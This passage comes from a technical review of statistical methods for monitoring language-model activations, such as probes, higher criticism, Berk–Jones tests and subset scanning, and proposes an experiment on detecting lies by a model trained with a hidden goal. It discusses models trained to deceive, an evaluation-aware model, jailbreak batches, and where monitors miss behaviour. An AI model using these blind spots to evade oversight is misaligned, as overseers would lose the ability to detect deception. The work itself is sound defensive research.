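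A training set can also leave it unclear what a probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe fitted to the true bit on those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the two bit values almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, but adding more conversations with allies could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the true bit and the expected answer match in all of them. The task is easier than real deception, because the prompt states the bit outright.

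Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each threat, but results from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that one probe can cover many threats if its training data are varied enough. The second study is probably the better guide to what is now possible, because the first used about 200 facts per training set and mostly a single small model. With either approach, someone must still anticipate the kind of behaviour, or at least know what question to ask about it.

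### Running a probe and a global test together

If a behaviour shifts ten neurons that aren't on a probe's list, the probe raises an alarm no more often than it does on normal inputs, however large the shift. BJ detects the same behaviour about 90% of the time if each of the ten neurons shifts by 4.

A monitor can run both and raise an alarm if either one does. Giving each half the false alarm rate keeps the total at or below 1%, even if the two are correlated. These are calculated powers for 4,096 independent neurons:

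| Monitor | Ten listed neurons shift by 1 | Ten other neurons shift by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% | 80% | 1% |
| BJ at 1% | at most 3% | about 90% |
| Both, at 0.5% each | about 72% | about 85% |

The combination scores 5 to 8 percentage points below the better method in each column and about 70 or more above the worse one. The loss from splitting the allowance is smaller at stricter rates, and the split doesn't have to be equal. Builders who mostly fear one well-understood behaviour could give its probe nine-tenths of the allowance.

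The global test could also supply examples for new probes. If human reviewers confirm a new kind of misbehaviour among its alarms, each confirmed case becomes a labelled example, and by the earlier calculation about fifty are enough for a good probe. The probe could then catch much fainter instances of the same behaviour. This works only if the first cases are strong enough for the global test to find and the false alarms are few enough for people to review. Because real neurons are correlated, both the global test and the probe would need thresholds set on clean inputs.

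### Activation monitors in late 2026

Laboratories have begun to use such monitors, but not as their main protection. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. He notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

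*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that needs no labelled examples. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The method doesn't require choosing neurons in advance, but someone still has to read the descriptions and decide which are worrying.

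According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of a potentially dangerous model, mainly because they cost far less to run than text monitors of similar accuracy. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. On the long BashArena tasks, a general question about unrequested actions produced too many false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

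## How have these tests performed on real neural networks?

Researchers have applied higher criticism (HC) and Berk–Jones (BJ) to neural networks mainly through subset scanning. Unlike a global test, which is applied to one input at a time, subset scanning searches a batch of inputs for the group of inputs and neurons whose p-values are jointly most extreme, so it can use a pattern that several inputs share.

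### How subset scanning works

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, describe the search, which has four steps:

1. Compute a rank p-value for every neuron on every input. This gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.
2. Choose a score for groups of rows and columns. If a group contains N p-values and N_α of them are below a cut-off α, its HC score is (N_α − Nα) / √(Nα(1 − α)). Its BJ score is the log likelihood ratio of the global test, applied to the same counts. The group keeps its highest score over a list of cut-offs.
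3. Hold the columns fixed and find the best rows. For each cut-off, sort the rows by the share of their p-values below it. Then score the top row, the top two, the top three and so on.
4. Hold those rows fixed and find the best columns in the same way. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score stops rising.

Sorting works because every row contributes the same number of p-values. Among all groups of 50 rows, the highest score therefore goes to the group with the most p-values below the cut-off, which is the top 50 rows. A batch of 800 inputs contains about 10²⁴¹ possible groups of rows, but the search scores only 800 of them for each cut-off. The alternation can get stuck at a group that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Cintas and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points.

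The method can detect a faint behaviour more easily when many inputs in a batch shift the same neurons. Suppose the neurons are independent, and 80 of 800 inputs carry a behaviour that shifts the same ten of 4,096 neurons by 2 standard deviations. On one of these inputs, about 211 p-values fall below 0.05 instead of the 205 expected by chance, an excess of less than half a standard deviation. But across all 80 inputs, those ten neurons give 800 p-values, and about 511 fall below 0.05 instead of 40, so the group's HC score is 76. There would be no such group if each input shifted a different ten neurons.

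### Image and audio models

Researchers used subset scanning on other kinds of network before they tried it on language models. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) scanned a speech recogniser to detect recordings altered to mislead it. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) compared a generative model's activations for creative and ordinary outputs.

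Cintas and colleagues compared how well HC and BJ detect computer-generated images. One experiment used real and generated images of handwritten digits. The table gives the AUROC in the network's second convolutional layer. For batches, this is the chance that a batch containing generated images scores higher than a batch of real ones.

| Inputs scanned | HC | BJ |
|---|---|---|
| Batches, half the images generated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
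| Batches, 30% generated | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Single images | 0.66 | 0.96 |

A short derivation suggests why the two scores differ so much on single images. When the scan can choose any neurons from one input, the best group for a given cut-off consists of exactly the neurons whose p-values are below it. The scores then reduce to

- HC: √(N_α(1 − α)/α)
- BJ: N_α · log(1/α)

The HC and BJ versions both differ from the global tests of the same names. For small cut-offs, the HC score is highest where N_α/α is highest, so it is nearly equivalent to the Simes test, which needs a large excess among the smallest p-values. The BJ score usually peaks at a very loose cut-off. With 4,096 independent neurons and a normal input, it peaks near α = 0.37, where the group contains about 1,500 neurons.

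BJ's success on single images therefore suggests that generated images shift many neurons. The same scan would do badly on a sparse signature. Forty neurons shifted by 3 would add only about 25 to the count of p-values below 0.37, which is less than one standard deviation. The global BJ test, however, detects that signature almost every time at a false alarm rate of 1%.

In the deepest layers the AUROC fell as low as 0.06, so batches with generated images nearly always scored lower than batches of real images. The p-values counted only unusually high activations, so generated images may have lowered the activations in those layers.

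On photographs of faces, precision (the share of flagged images that were generated) was 94% in the best layer when half the batch was generated. Recall (the share of generated images that the scan flagged) was 90%. When only 10% of the batch was generated, recall was 94%, but precision dropped to 48%. Cintas and colleagues found that scanning the images one at a time worked better when 10% or less of the batch was generated.

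These results provide less evidence about detecting unknown behaviours than they appear to, because the scanned networks had already learned to tell real images from generated ones, so their activations carried that distinction. The scan was also slow, taking 62 seconds for one image on a desktop computer and about four minutes for 1,000.

### True and false statements about cities

Rateike and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2023. They scanned OPT 6.7B and the smaller BERT, which has 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers. The inputs were short statements about cities, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." The reference set was 1,500 true statements. They averaged the results over ten test batches, each with 800 statements, 10% of them false.

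The models read these statements but didn't write them, so the experiment tests whether reading a false statement leaves a trace in a model's activations. It doesn't test whether the method can catch a model that is making something up.

Rateike and colleagues tried two ways to detect both increases and decreases in activation. One scans for high activations and for low activations separately and flags every statement that either scan finds. The other uses two-sided p-values, removes the group it finds and scans the rest again, for three rounds in total. Both used HC as the score in the main experiments.

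For comparison, they trained a classifier on about 3,400 labelled statements about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts. The next table shows the results for OPT. The last two columns are calculated from the average recall and average number of statements flagged.

| Method | Layer | Precision | Recall | False statements flagged, of 80 | True statements flagged, of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
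| High and low scans combined | 20 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 48 | 59 |
| High and low scans combined | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33 | 27 |
| Two-sided scan, three rounds | 20 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 59 | 324 |
| Two-sided scan, three rounds | 24 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 55 | 322 |
| Trained classifier | 20 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 59 | 121 |
| Trained classifier | 24 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 60 | 160 |

The combined scan flagged far fewer true statements than the classifier but missed more false ones. Rateike and colleagues conclude that the two perform comparably, even though the scan's reference set contained no false statements. The comparison somewhat favours the scan, because its reference set included statements about cities, the topic of the test, while the classifier's training data did not.

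The results also varied a great deal between batches. For the combined scan in layer 24, the precision of 0.69 had a standard deviation of 0.27 across the ten batches. An appendix gives a second set of results for the same method, apparently in the same layer, with an average precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.46. With BERT, every method had a precision between 0.07 and 0.13, about the same as flagging statements at random.

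Precision improved when more of the batch was false. In the appendix results, the combined scan's precision rose to 0.93 with 20% false statements and to 1.00 with 50%, but its recall stayed below 0.3. On half-false batches, the two-sided scan found a quarter of the false statements in its first round and another quarter in its second, with no mistakes in either. Recall may be low because false statements about cities leave several different patterns and each round finds one of them.

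Rateike and colleagues also scanned for toxic text and stereotypes. With 10% unwanted text, precision in OPT was at most 0.19 for toxicity and 0.13 for stereotypes. With 50% stereotypes, the combined scan reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93 in layer 24. But the reference texts in the stereotype test had continuations unrelated to their context, so the scan may have detected whether a continuation made sense rather than whether it was a stereotype. Replacing HC with BJ changed most of the results only slightly.

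In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), from the same group, later looked for the layers where models' representations of different characteristics, values and beliefs differ most. They found large differences only in the final third of the layers. They aimed to locate these differences, not to flag unwanted behaviour.

### What the city experiment says about sparse signatures

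Rateike and colleagues used HC, but not at the very small p-values that make it useful for sparse signatures. They searched p-value cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.5. In theory, the best cut-off for ten neurons shifted by 2 is a score of 4, which is a p-value of about 0.00003. A wider search could not have reached that cut-off, because the smallest p-value possible with their 1,500 reference statements was about 0.0007.

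The disadvantage of the mild cut-offs is clearer for a stronger signature. If ten of 4,096 independent neurons shift by 4, the count of p-values below 0.05 rises by about 9, or 0.7 standard deviations. The count below 0.0002 rises by about 7, or seven standard deviations, because only one is expected by chance.

The scan's strength must therefore have come from pooling statements. This makes the scan better suited to an audit, in which someone assembles a batch of statements to find out whether a model represents a certain distinction, than to a monitor that must decide whether to withhold a single answer.

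The groups of neurons were not sparse either, since the theory's limit for a sparse signature in this layer is 64 neurons. With 10% false statements, the first round of the two-sided scan picked 15% of the layer, and the three rounds together picked 75%. With 20% or 50% false statements, the first round picked about 7%, or 300 neurons. The scan probably picked some of these by chance, so 300 is not a reliable count of how many neurons had shifted.

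### Why a search over groups needs its own threshold

A scan always returns a most anomalous group, even from a batch with nothing wrong in it. On a single harmless input with 4,096 independent neurons, the scan can collect the 205 neurons with p-values below 0.05. Because every p-value in that group is small, its HC score is about 62. A standardised excess of 62 would be overwhelming evidence if the group had been chosen in advance, but it is ordinary when the scan selects neurons for their small p-values. It is also not far below the score of 76 for 80 inputs that share a real signature.

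Wang and colleagues measured this effect in graphs, where the search covers connected groups of nodes. On four sets of clean data, the best BJ scores were between 132 and 2,677. High scores on clean data mean a monitor needs a high threshold, which reduces its statistical power. They also bias the search towards mild cut-offs and towards large groups full of nodes that have small p-values by chance.

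Ordinary BJ compares the share of small p-values in a group with α, the share expected in a group chosen at random, while their calibrated version compares it with α′, the average share in the best group of the same size on clean data. In the example of the single harmless input, α′ is close to 1 for groups of 205 neurons, so the group that scored 62 would no longer stand out.

Wang and colleagues simulated shifts of 1.5 to 5 in about 1% of the nodes of five real networks. Calibration greatly improved accuracy, measured by the F-score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The calibrated scan averaged 0.603, compared with 0.451 for the best of six earlier methods. The same search without calibration did worse than five of those six. They also derived formulas that replace the simulations and run at least 400 times faster, but lose some accuracy when signals are faint.

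α′ was estimated by redrawing p-values independently, which is not suitable for correlated neurons. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) instead simulates whole datasets from a model that includes the correlations, scans each one and sets the alarm threshold from the highest scores.

For a language model, clean batches could replace the simulated datasets, just as clean inputs can calibrate a global test. But each batch gives only one score, so a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 clean batches. With 800 statements per batch, that is 79,200 statements, and the city dataset has only about 3,800 true ones.

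### Models trained to behave oddly

Like a global test, mechanistic anomaly detection aims to learn what a model's internal activity normally looks like and flag departures from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had trained to behave in two ways, depending on the name in the prompt. The models were to answer correctly if the name came from one list, with names like Alice, and use a faulty rule if it came from another, with names like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and several other subjects.

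The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and twelve new names from each list, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a name. An earlier version of the data had only one name of each kind. Adding names made detection harder or no easier for every subject but one.

The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors.

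| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from the normal average after whitening, so it is close to a sum of squared scores. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Quantum entropy had an advantage over the others because it also used the unlabelled test inputs to find directions in which they varied unusually.

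The third detector comes closest to testing for sparse signatures. It counts the autoencoder features that are active on an input but were never active on the trusted inputs. It did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. In these experiments, the sparse count therefore found little that the Mahalanobis distance, a dense sum, missed.

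Performance varied widely between subjects. For addition, the mean AUROC across detectors was 0.86 with Mistral and 0.93 with Llama. For city populations, it was 0.91 with Mistral and 0.49 with Llama, which is no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better evaluations.

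They also measured the separation between the two kinds of activity by dividing the squared distance between their average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This roughly matches the theory for dense signatures. In a layer with 4,096 independent neurons of equal variance, a ratio of 0.01 would raise the sum of squared scores by 41, less than half its standard deviation of 91. A ratio of 0.1 would raise it by 410, or 4.5 standard deviations. The match may be partly luck, because real neurons are not independent and their variances differ.

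Ten neurons shifted by 4 would give a ratio of only 0.04, so most of these detectors could miss them. A sparse test such as BJ would still detect them about 90% of the time at a false alarm rate of 1% if the neurons were independent. Johnston and colleagues didn't include HC or BJ, and they report AUROC rather than power at a fixed false alarm rate.

### Testing batches of prompts

Some attackers try many variations of a harmful request until one gets through, and each prompt may look innocent by itself. In 2026, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposed comparing a whole batch of prompts with attack-free traffic. The method applies a calibrated two-sample test to the model's hidden states to check whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. It needs no examples of attacks, and it returns the activation features that account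 for the difference.

On a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features separated the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests with elaborate framing, which lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Jailbreaks may therefore have at least two signatures, much as the false statements about cities seemed to fall into several patterns.

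*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) applies a similar approach to scientific data, network intrusions and the outputs of generative models. Its method learns a likelihood ratio between a sample and an anomaly-free reference set, using only a handful of bell-shaped functions in a space of thousands of dimensions. "Sparse" in the title refers to the number of these functions, not of shifted coordinates.

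Batch tests are straightforward to calibrate when clean traffic is plentiful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for customers who are trying to copy a model by sending it many queries. It uses numerical summaries of the queries, not neurons. It sets its threshold on batches of harmless queries and checks the false alarm rate on a separate pool of harmless queries. It also tests batches that mix harmless queries with an attacker's, which shows how diluted an attack can be before the detector misses it.

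### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested HC or BJ on deception at a controlled false alarm rate, though the data for such a test largely exist. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a cloud provider. When the model denies having this goal, the same words are a lie if the user is an enterprise customer but true if the user is on the free tier.

An experiment with this model could run as follows:

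1. Collect 1,000 false denials and 1,000 true ones with matching wording. Give the same prompts to a version of the model without the hidden goal, for which every denial is true.
2. Collect clean responses from separate conversations, including some about the model's goals. Use about 40,000 to learn each neuron's normal activations and the correlations between neurons, 99,999 to set the thresholds, and another 100,000 to check the false alarm rate.
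3. Run the largest score, HC⁺, BJ and the sum of squares on each response, both before and after removing common factors. Include a trained probe for comparison.
4. Add artificial signatures to the recorded activations of some clean responses, such as ten neurons shifted by 4 or forty shifted by 3.
5. Report how often each test raises an alarm on each set of responses, at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%.

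At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 100,000 clean responses should produce about 100 alarms, enough to notice if the true rate were twice as high. With 1,000 lies, the standard error of the measured power would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers should choose the layer and the number of factors on separate data, because the best of many combinations will look good by chance.

The version without the hidden goal is an essential control, because the differences between enterprise and free-tier prompts could by themselves change some neurons' activity. If a test raises as many alarms on enterprise prompts for this version as for the one with the hidden goal, it is detecting the difference in prompts rather than lying.

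The artificial signatures would help to explain a failure. If BJ missed both these and the lies, the problem would be with the test, perhaps because of correlations that factor removal hadn't dealt with. If it found the artificial signatures but not the lies, then the lies shift fewer neurons, shift them less, or shift so many that a sparse test is unsuitable. The sum of squares would help to identify the last case, as would counting how many more neurons exceed each cut-off on a lie than on the matching true denial.

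The theory would gain the most support if BJ caught many more lies than either the largest score or the sum of squares at the same false alarm rate. That would be the first direct evidence that deception leaves a sparse, faint signature that these tests can use. The evidence would still come from only one model, which researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, so the next step would be to repeat the experiment on the other secret-goal models and on lies that arise without such training.
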